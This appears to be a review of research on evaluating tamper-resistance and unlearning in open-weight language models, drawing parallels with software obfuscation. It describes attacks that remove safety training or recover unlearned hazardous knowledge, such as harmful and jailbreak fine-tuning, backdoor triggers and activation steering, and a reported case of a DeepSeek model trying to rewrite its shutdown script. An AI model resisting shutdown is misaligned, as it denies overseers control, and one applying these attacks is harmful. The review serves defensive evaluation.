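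OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The tampered version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models.

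The rival models were not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning would probably have made them more capable too, so the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, and the finding that gpt-oss adds little is conservative. The study also gives no worst case for DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen. Wallace and colleagues admit that a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and they didn't try to teach the model the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their questions were benign proxies for dangerous work.

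However, gpt-oss is a far more realistic sample than an 8-billion-parameter research model, and specialists supplied the attack data and test questions. But it is only one model, and the study shows little about tamper-resistance because nobody had tried to make the model's refusals hard to remove. The one safeguard that might have lasted was mild data filtering, which roughly halved the amount of material from several biological data sets. The filtering seems to have done very little, since OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, scored about the same in biology without it.

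### Which developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each of the leading organisations. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test. The other nine reports, including those for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, did not mention any. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. None of the ten reports mentioned training for tamper-resistance, although six described some filtering of training data for safety.

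These are counts of what companies disclosed. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. As an example of a mention that reveals little, Dombrowski and colleagues cite Meta, which reported assessing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results.

OpenAI is no longer the only developer to report such a test. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It doesn't place either model at the frontier,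 so Casper and colleagues' finding about frontier models may still stand on a strict reading.

Developers in China, home to most of the strongest open-weight models, have begun to write tests into policy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before open release. Z.AI, one of its two authors, makes the GLM models. According to the framework, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, API access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. That account doesn't specify whether anyone fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards.

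DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will switch off its external filters and retest each model in four areas of risk before releasing the weights. This is better than testing the model behind filters that won't come with the download, and the difference may matter a good deal in practice. In an outside test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. But a model without filters still has its refusal training, and ChinaTechNews mentions no plan to fine-tune that away. The gpt-oss result on threat questions shows how misleading a score can be while refusals are in place.

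Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. The published worst-case studies of gpt-oss and Inkling cover none of them, so the evidence on tampering largely lacks the models that attackers have most reason to choose.

### Relying on a few shared samples

Obfuscation researchers mostly test on their own programs, so their results are hard to compare. Tamper-resistance researchers have moved towards the opposite problem, because many of their results depend on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a handful of tests. But their evaluations still aren't fully standardised. Hossain and colleagues checked the papers behind four well-known defences for three common ways of scoring harm. Two papers had used none of them, and the other two had no method in common.

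A small set of shared samples carries a risk, because designers know the model and the questions in advance and can keep adjusting a defence until it works on them. TAR's failure to carry over from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to two other models is consistent with this. The harm tests also aren't interchangeable. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, scores on three other harm tests tended to rise too, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. These correlations show that the tests measure related things, but they are weak enough that the ranking of two defences could change if researchers used another test.

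Public questions can also become unreliable as a test once developers train a model on them. OpenAI trained its tampered gpt-oss on WMDP, for example, so a high WMDP score from that model may mean only that it has seen the answers.

De Sutter and colleagues recommend publishing a larger and more realistic set of samples for obfuscation research, but this is only partly feasible for language models. Dombrowski and colleagues would ideally score models on realistic requests for help with weapons, checking the responses against answers written by experts. They knew of no such test, and point out that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

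## What a measurement of strength has to show

Even on a realistic program or model, researchers can measure the wrong thing. De Sutter and colleagues divide the measurements in obfuscation papers into cost and strength, and strength mainly into potency and resilience. A protection can be potent without being resilient, so a paper that reports only potency can mislead readers even if all its numbers are correct.

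### A disguised key

Suppose a program contains the secret key "KEY". An attacker could find it by searching the program file for readable text, so the developer uses an obfuscator to disguise it. A computer stores each letter as a number, such as 75 for K. The obfuscator combines each number with 42 using XOR, an operation on binary digits that undoes itself when applied twice with the same number. 75 XOR 42 is 97, the number for "a", and the whole key becomes "aos". The program applies XOR with 42 again just before it needs the key, which restores "KEY".

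A search for readable text now turns up "aos", which looks like any other data. The disguise has high potency against this kind of search because it makes the asset much harder to find. Its resilience, or resistance to attacks on the protection itself, is poor. An attacker who notices the decoding routine can run it on all the data in the file and undo every disguise of this kind in seconds.

De Sutter and colleagues define potency relative to a particular analysis, so one protection can have several potencies. The disguised key has no potency against someone who pauses the program after the decoding step and reads its memory. Cost is the running time, memory and program size that a protection adds, which for the disguised key amount to a few instructions.

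### What obfuscation papers measure

The survey includes 248 goodware papers on obfuscation in which the researchers implemented a protection. They measured its cost about twice as often as its potency:

| What the researchers measured | Papers | Share of 248 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 197 | 79% |
| Potency | 97 | 39% |
| Resilience | 40 | 16% |
| Stealth | 21 | 8% |
| No aspect of strength | 92 | 37% |

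De Sutter and colleagues call the last figure "astonishingly high". Papers in A* and A venues do better, but 22% of those with an implemented obfuscation still have no strength measurement. Resilience measurements are also more common in these venues. They appear in 33% of goodware obfuscation papers, while potency measurements appear in 37%. Only 10% have both, so even in the best venues readers can rarely compare potency and resilience for the same protection.

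The most common strength measurement was code complexity, which 48 of the 248 papers reported. De Sutter points out that researchers disagree about whether complexity scores reflect how hard even ordinary code is to understand. The scores are even more doubtful for obfuscated code, because adding useless code also raises them.

A researcher can easily measure how much a protection slows a program by timing the program with and without it. Strength is harder to measure because many protections have no agreed measure of it, and the professional tools that attackers use are difficult to work with. Some protections also stop a tool from working at all. To judge one that blocks debuggers, a researcher has to compare a whole attack that uses a debugger with one that doesn't. De Sutter and colleagues suspect that researchers skip strength measurements because of this effort, not because they consider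 them irrelevant.

### Asking a model and tampering with it

The distinction applies fairly well to unlearning, where the asset is dangerous knowledge. A low score on WMDP when researchers simply ask the model the questions resembles potency, because the ordinary way of getting the knowledge no longer works. A low score after tampering resembles resilience. The cost is whatever general ability the model lost when the developer applied the safeguard.

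Che, Casper and colleagues measured all three in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models against eleven attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 0.25, and a conversation score from 0 to 1. Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text. RMU is the method Li and colleagues published with WMDP. Representation rerouting disrupts the internal processing behind harmful answers.

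| Method | WMDP, simply asked | WMDP, best prompt attack | WMDP, best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Tampering restored almost all the accuracy that representation rerouting had removed, while the best of five prompt attacks raised the score by only two points. Prompt attacks alone would therefore make the method look nearly perfect. Four other methods that Che and colleagues tested also ended between 0.64 and 0.71 after tampering. Only TAR resisted tampering, but the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

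Che and colleagues also ranked the methods before any attack, with a single score:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

A perfect method scores 1. Representation rerouting lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, so it scores 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38 and scores only 0.09. The formula combines the equivalents of potency and cost but leaves out resilience, which is why the method with the best score of all eight could lose nearly all of its effect after a short fine-tuning run. Che and colleagues also reported the results of the attacks, so their conclusion was not misleading.

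Even when researchers simply ask a model questions, its score depends on how they ask. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the first released version of a TAR model meant to lack knowledge of biological weapons. With the standard WMDP prompt, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the whole reply to find the chosen answer, it scored above 45%. TAR's designers had meanwhile found biology material in the data they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They released a second version without that material, and its score did not jump under the same change.

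### Hidden or removed

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge was removed or only hidden, as the XOR disguise hid the key. The difference matters for an open-weight model because an attacker may be able to recover hidden knowledge with a little fine-tuning on harmless text, but has to supply any knowledge that was removed, as with data filtering.

In 2024, several groups tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights. They fine-tuned unlearned models on data that lacked the answers to the test questions. If the models then regained the knowledge, it must have been in the weights already.

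Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried this on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared RMU with NPO, which uses examples of hazardous answers to train the model away from giving them, and with DPO, which they used for ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. They then fine-tuned each protected model on ten examples from the "retain set", the general biology text that unlearning is supposed to leave alone. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions, which the original model answered with 64.4% accuracy:

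| Protection | Before the attack | After ten general biology examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% |

RMU did no better than refusal training, which nobody expects to remove knowledge. NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs that it works more deeply, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. With 1,000 retain examples, the knowledge came back in full under all three protections.

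In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker part of the forgotten material. In one experiment, they trained a model on the Harry Potter books and related text, then made it unlearn them. They set aside every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" and fine-tuned the model on a sample of the rest. If the unlearning had been light, the fine-tuned model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests. Heavier unlearning made the name harder to recover.

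Hu and colleagues also made models unlearn WMDP's hazardous material and then fine-tuned them on general information from public articles, after checking that none of it directly answered a test question. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade after one unlearning method was 1.27, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.2. This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results, because the grade reflects relevance and the unlearned model had often produced gibberish. Part of the gain may come from the model writing coherent sentences again. For RMU, the result depended on the test. They easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences.

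The same pitfall recurs in tests of models trained to resist tampering. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and its designers wrote that it works by removing information about harmful representations. They tested it against as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the released RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They also fine-tuned the second TAR model on its own retain set and recovered most of its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Harmful examples are a natural choice for measuring resilience, but they can't show whether the information is gone, and testing with harmless ones changed the conclusion.

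### Whether the attack taught the answers

One objection is that the fine-tuning taught the model the answers afresh. If so, the experiment shows little about the safeguard, just as pasting in a key from elsewhere shows little about how well a program's own key was hidden. The objection has some force against the experiments of Che and colleagues, because some of their attacks trained the model on the biology papers it was supposed to forget. It applies less to fine-tuning on ten general biology examples, although these could still contain a useful fact or two.

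Łucki and colleagues partly answered it with attacks that involve no training. In one, they compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, calculated the average direction in which unlearning had shifted them in each layer, and removed that direction while the model ran. RMU's accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, although its weights were unchanged. The correction in each layer was the same for every question, so it could hardly have supplied the answers to 1,273 questions. In another attack, they deleted the 0.9% of weights most responsible for RMU's effect, and accuracy rose to 54.0%. This evidence is very strong for RMU but less complete for NPO, which reached only 45.1% and 40.4% under the same two attacks.

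Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, met the objection through the design of the test. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

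Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimated it with facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. As a comparison they gave the original model the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning

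For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept nearly all of the model's other abilities. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model scored 61.6% after the attack, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have regained 81% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

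Two further experiments checked the method, using random birthdays for made-up people. In the first, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It got at most 31.2% right, not far above guessing, so fine-tuning on some birthdays taught it little about the others. In the second, they stored the birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then allowed unlearning to change only the second half, which guaranteed that the information was still there. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

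A failure to recover knowledge is much harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack might miss facts that are hidden one by one in separate places in a model. Hu and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", made it unlearn them, and retrained it on text that included "Anthony" but never "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it again in every test. When the pair had appeared only once, the model never produced it, even though it had memorised those lists exactly before the unlearning. An attacker with a better cue might still have recovered the pair.

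How well unlearning works also depends on how the model acquired the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not much better than guessing. The same methods failed on knowledge from the original training. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they can control what the model has seen, but Deeb and Roger conclude that this can make unlearning look more robust than it is. The dangerous knowledge that developers want to remove comes from the original training.

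### Later work on relearning

Most of these experiments used methods from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since tried to design unlearning that withstands them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless text revives forgotten knowledge mainly because its sentence structure is similar to that of the forgotten text, and that a related topic, the usual explanation, plays only a limited part. Breaking up the repetitive structure of the text to be forgotten suppressed this relearning consistently, made unlearning faster and reduced damage to the model's other abilities.

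One of Hu and colleagues' results fits this explanation. When they retrained their model on lists of English female names, which have the same form as the forgotten lists but different contents, it recovered the missing pair in 20% of tests. Retraining on Japanese text that ended with "Anthony" recovered the pair in only 9%, no more than gibberish did. But English text ending with "Anthony" succeeded every time, so the content mattered as well.

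The new method may remove more knowledge, or it may hide that knowledge from one particular attack. Resistance to harmless fine-tuning doesn't show which, just as a failed search for a key doesn't prove that the key is absent. The attacks on activations and individual weights would also be a useful check, because they don't depend on finding the right text.

Removal may also be more than a developer needs. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model could be safe enough if its knowledge were very hard to reach but not removed. They prefer to test for removal because researchers find it difficult to establish how hard the knowledge is to reach, and have often overestimated it.

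### What a defence costs

Obfuscation researchers measure overhead too often relative to strength. The TAR paper has the opposite problem, because it tests TAR against many attacks but measures side effects on the model's general abilities too narrowly, mainly with multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

Qi and colleagues found that the two released biology versions of TAR scored about 55% on that test, down from 65.7% for the model without the defence. The loss was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model has to work through in writing. Accuracy there fell from 74.4% to 1.5% for the first version and 4.8% for the second, and many of the answers were nonsense. The second version also garbled its replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", so some of its improved safety seems to have come with a loss of ability to answer ordinary biology questions.

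Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss on MMLU-Pro. Before any tampering, the TAR model they downloaded scored about 0.18, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Eight percentage points of the drop came from answers that ignored the required format, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a lack of knowledge. The other 19 or so came from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did even more damage. They lowered the scores of Llama models from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, about chance level, and the models were still largely open to attack.

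How much TAR worsens the model depends on the test. Che and colleagues found that it lowered the model's conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12. Qi and colleagues, using a test from the same family and possibly different versions of the model, found a drop only from 6.8 to between 5.3 and 5.6 out of 10. A developer deciding whether to use TAR would want to know which result is closer to everyday use.

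Such losses also make resilience harder to interpret. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable" because the model was so poor to begin with. A model that writes nonsense is of little use to an attacker and will tend to score as safer on a harm test such as StrongREJECT. Some of the resistance may therefore be a side effect of the damage.

### The usefulness limit on attacks

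Attacks can ruin models too. For example, a full fine-tuning run cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues usually limit the loss to a tenth of the original accuracy, which would have required the model to keep about 53%.

They present the limit as a practical precaution against attacks that exploit the harm test. When they allowed a capability loss of a fifth, harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A safety claim based on the stricter limit therefore doesn't cover an attacker who would accept a somewhat less capable model.

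A single measure of usefulness can also miss damage. Łucki and colleagues found that placing certain strings of text before a question raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. This was good evidence that the model still had the knowledge, but poor evidence that an attacker could use it. The strings that worked best did not always restore the model's ability to converse, and with others it conversed normally again but often gave wrong and overconfident answers.

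The limit is also relative to each model's own starting score. An attack on the undefended Llama model has to keep an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.41, but an attack on the TAR model needs to keep only 0.16, not far above guessing. Applying the 0.41 limit to both models would instead make TAR appear unbreakable. The TAR model scores below 0.41 before any attack, so an attack would count as successful only if it also repaired the model's general abilities.

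## Which attacks a defence is tested against

An attacker with a copy of a program or model can choose how to attack it, and will usually take the easiest route that works, which De Sutter and colleagues call the path of least resistance. Testing a defence against one attack can show that this attack has become harder, but an attacker may not need to use it.

Suppose a vendor protects a licence check with an obfuscation that makes disassemblers produce nonsense. The protection looks excellent when tested with a disassembler. A real attacker would probably then switch to a debugger, type a wrong key, wait for the error message, and look at what the program did just before it. If that takes an extra ten minutes, the protection has delayed the attacker by ten minutes, however badly the disassembler did.

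Attackers can also adapt to a specific defence, since researchers publish how their defences work. An attacker who knows that a program hides its keys by XORing them with 42 only has to reverse that step. Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU in a similar way by measuring the shift that unlearning had caused in the model's activations and subtracting it. An adaptive attack can take far less work than a general one, and a defence that has been tested only against general attacks may fail against it.

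### Attacks in obfuscation papers

Of the 248 goodware papers that implemented an obfuscation, 133 (54%) ran no analysis method against it, 54 (22%) ran one, and 61 ran more than one. Some of the 133 reported only a strength score, such as code complexity. Papers in the best venues did better, but 11 of 41 ran none. Papers that obfuscate malware also did better, and 81% ran at least one analysis method, probably because malware detectors are an obvious thing to test against and easy to run.

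The choice of attacks matters as well as their number. De Sutter and colleagues found that pattern matching, which searches a program for known sequences of code, appears in 72 papers about attacking software but only 33 about protecting it. An earlier survey had found that even simple obfuscations defeat pattern matching, but it considered only searches for the original code. An attacker can also search for the protection itself, such as opaque predicates that all share one formula.

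Adaptive attacks are rarer still. Only 7 of the 571 papers both introduce a new technique and test how an opponent might respond to it. One of them, a 2022 paper by Schloegel and others, presents new obfuscations and a new attack. The attack outperformed existing attacks on older obfuscations but did not fully succeed against the new obfuscations. This is much better evidence of their strength than the failure of an old attack would have been.

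Researchers rarely make even easy adaptations to their tools. IDA Pro, the most popular commercial disassembler, accepts plug-ins, and professional testers write their own to cope with obfuscated code. Sixty-three of the surveyed papers used IDA Pro, but only six customised it beyond adding a standard tool for comparing programs. Of the 15 that were specifically about disassembly or reconstructing a program's structure, only two improved the disassembler.

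### How TAR simulates its attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues ran far more attacks than most obfuscation papers do, and they built attacks into the defence itself. TAR's training works roughly as follows:

1. Apply an initial safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values.
2. Choose a simulated attack and use it to fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps.
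3. At intervals along that run, test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
4. Test the original model on ordinary text to see how far its behaviour has drifted.
5. Adjust the original weights to improve both results, discard the copy and go back to step 2.

The version that restricts biological knowledge repeats this loop 750 times. Testing the copy at intervals saves a lot of computing, because one 64-step run then replaces a set of shorter attacks.

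In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, the training looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over the simulated attacks. L_retain is the model's prediction error on ordinary text plus the squared distance between its activations there and the activations it had before this training. The two λs set how much each goal counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for resistance and 1 for ordinary behaviour.

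L_TR measures how far the attack has succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, it is the sum of p × log p over all possible next words, where p is the probability the attacked copy gives each one. This sum is lowest when every word is equally likely. With only two possible words, probabilities of 50% and 50% give −0.69, while 99% and 1% give −0.06, so minimising L_TR pushes the attacked copy towards guessing at random. For refusals, L_TR instead falls when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

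In step 5, TAR takes a shortcut by treating the attacker's total change to the weights as fixed. It works out which adjustment would help the attacked copy and applies that adjustment directly to the original. Calculating the ideal adjustment would require tracing how a small change in the original weights carries through all the attacker's updates, which would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

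The simulated attacks on biological knowledge number only six, and they are similar. They use three choices of training text, each at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004. All six adjust every weight with the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates).

### Twenty-six similar attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. The attacked model answered an average of 35.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for a model with no defence. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions faced 24 attacks each and averaged 27.1% and 28.6%, close to chance. The refusal version did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

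The biology result was a large improvement on earlier methods, and the resistance clearly carried over to longer attacks than TAR had trained against. But the 26 attacks were mostly variations on one. All of them used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example text. Twenty-four adjusted every weight and two used LoRA. Twenty trained on the same collection of biology text, which TAR's simulated attacks had also used, and only two trained on hazardous text that was new to TAR. No attack had a learning rate above 0.00004, the highest in TAR's own training.

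Many of the variations changed the optimiser, the batch size or the learning-rate schedule. Some of these changes probably tested very little. When Hossain and colleagues included three optimisers in their search for attacks on an undefended Llama model, they found no stronger attack than with the usual optimiser. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 produced stronger attacks. The optimiser might matter more against a defended model, but changing the data or the learning rate is a better place to start.

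Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was weaker against some attacks. Its resistance varied under LoRA and under some learning rates not used in its training, and they describe it as sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks. When Qi and colleagues re-ran the tests, they found that even the order of the training examples could change the result of a 1,000-step attack.

The average also hides the highest score, which matters most to an attacker, who can try several attacks and keep the best result. If 24 attacks leave a model at 30% and two bring it to 65%, the average is under 33%, but the attacker can use the model that scores 65%. TAR scored near chance under nearly all the attacks, so its biology average of 35.2% implies that a few attacks raised the score much higher.

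TAR's designers tried to beat their own defence and found that early versions failed against an attack that mixed hazardous text with ordinary text in successive stages. They added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated attacks used in training, and accuracy after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that TAR can train a model to resist a known attack, but it also means that the final model was trained against a version of an attack that counted towards its test score. A fairer test would have used new attacks, ideally from someone trying to break the final version before release, because an openly released model can't be patched afterwards.

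### TamperBench

TamperBench gives the attacker more freedom. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by defences such as TAR and representation rerouting, and released by the designers of those defences.

Each model faced nine attacks. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text from books, once with all the weights and once with LoRA, to imitate a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The ninth kept the weights fixed and searched for numerical inputs that would make the model give harmful answers. These inputs don't correspond to any real words.

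For the eight fine-tuning attacks, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using earlier results to choose the next combination. It could vary the prompt format, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, and the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001, which is 25 times the highest rate in TAR's tests. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful attempt that stayed within their usual limit on how much ability the model could lose. They ran the ninth attack with a single published configuration because each run took seven or eight times as much computing.

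Every model gave way to at least one attack. The highest StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21. These are the average scores for the six harmful fine-tuning attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker trains on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples that present the request as serving another goal | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Plain harmful examples | 0.82 |
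| LoRA fine-tuning | Plain harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a fixed trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a neutral-sounding framing | 0.76 |

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most successful attack on 14 of the 21 models, so testing with it alone would have understated the danger for the other seven. The averages for the six attacks differ fairly little, though, so for undefended models, which of them is used matters less than searching reasonably well over settings.

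Among the released defences, CRL, which trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, made almost no difference to malicious attacks: its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, and the attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended one. However, the TAR model had lost much of its general ability before any attack.

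TAR's result also depends on how researchers grade the answers. Hossain and colleagues rescored everything with a smaller grading model. Under malicious attacks, TAR then averaged 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76, a much bigger benefit than in the worst-case comparison. The average is some indication of how long an attacker may have to search, but the worst case is closer to what a patient attacker ends up with.

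Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) had average scores under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

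Their checks on the rebuilt code show how testing against a single attack could have made the defences look better. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker as little as possible. In one LoRA attack on the older Llama-2-7B, it reduced the harmfulness score from 0.18 to 0.03. That five-sixths reduction proves little, because an attack that reaches only 0.18 on an undefended model is weak. CTRL, which rewrites training data to make it cleaner, reduced the score from 0.58 to 0.37 in a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its average score was at least 0.70 in the full search on the closely related Llama 3 models.

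Testing against too few attacks is therefore a pitfall that recurs in tests of tamper-resistance, by the standard that someone must show it changed a conclusion. The search keeps the best of 40 slightly noisy results, which overstates the attacker's success a little, but nowhere near enough to explain scores above 0.74. More importantly, the search adapts an attack's settings to each model but doesn't design a new attack around the defence. A defence that fails TamperBench has therefore failed against fairly ordinary attacks, and passing wouldn't show that it can withstand an adaptive attacker.

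### Retuned defences and a weaker attack

The test arguably favoured the attacker, who got 40 attempts, while the seven defences ran with default settings, sometimes on models they had never been tuned for. Several of the defences were also designed to resist a much weaker attacker.

Hossain and colleagues addressed both points for Booster and for a version of TAR. They limited the attacker to 64 training steps and to data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Within those limits, they first searched for the best attack on the undefended model, then for the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the best attack on the retuned defence.

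Within those limits, retuning helped. Booster's score after the attack had been 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and retuning cut it to 0.07 on the Qwen model but only to 0.41 on the Llama one. TAR's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The attacker had searched again, so the low scores can't be simply the result of a defence learning to stop one particular attack. In five of six cases, the retuned defence also damaged the model's abilities less than the default version did.

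Every version, retuned or not, scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack. Poor default settings therefore explain part of the defences' failure against weak attackers, but hardly any of their failure against strong ones. The search for defence settings used only the weak attack, so settings tuned against the strong one might have done better.

### When a limited threat model is enough

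Designers can also reply that they never claimed to stop every attack. De Sutter and colleagues accept that a new protection may target a single attack strategy, but they still recommend testing it against others, especially attacks on the protection itself.

The reply works well if something outside the defence keeps attackers within the stated limits. For example, a company that keeps its model's weights private and fine-tunes the model on customers' data can cap the number of steps and screen out most harmful examples. An attack with 64 steps and 2% harmful data may then be close to the worst it faces, so Booster's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B is reassuring. Nobody can impose such a cap on a model that people have downloaded. An attacker who fails after 64 steps can continue, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken under continued training.

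A designer could also claim only that a defence reduces accidental harm. A developer who adapts a model for an innocent purpose isn't looking for the settings that do most harm. In TamperBench, CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Both figures come from the worst settings the search could find, so ordinary users would probably see less harm than either suggests. These results give some support to the limited claim for CRL, even though it did almost nothing against malicious attacks.

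Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably leave attackers who could train their own model out of TAR's threat model, but they also exclude jailbreak prompts, which anyone who has the weights can type. Before any tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time on TAR's refusal version and 14.7% of the time on the ordinary refusal-trained model. Fine-tuning was still the more effective attack, but the defence had made jailbreaking, which takes the least effort, more likely to succeed. In 2026, both *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav) found that methods needing no training also defeat some defences built to resist fine-tuning.

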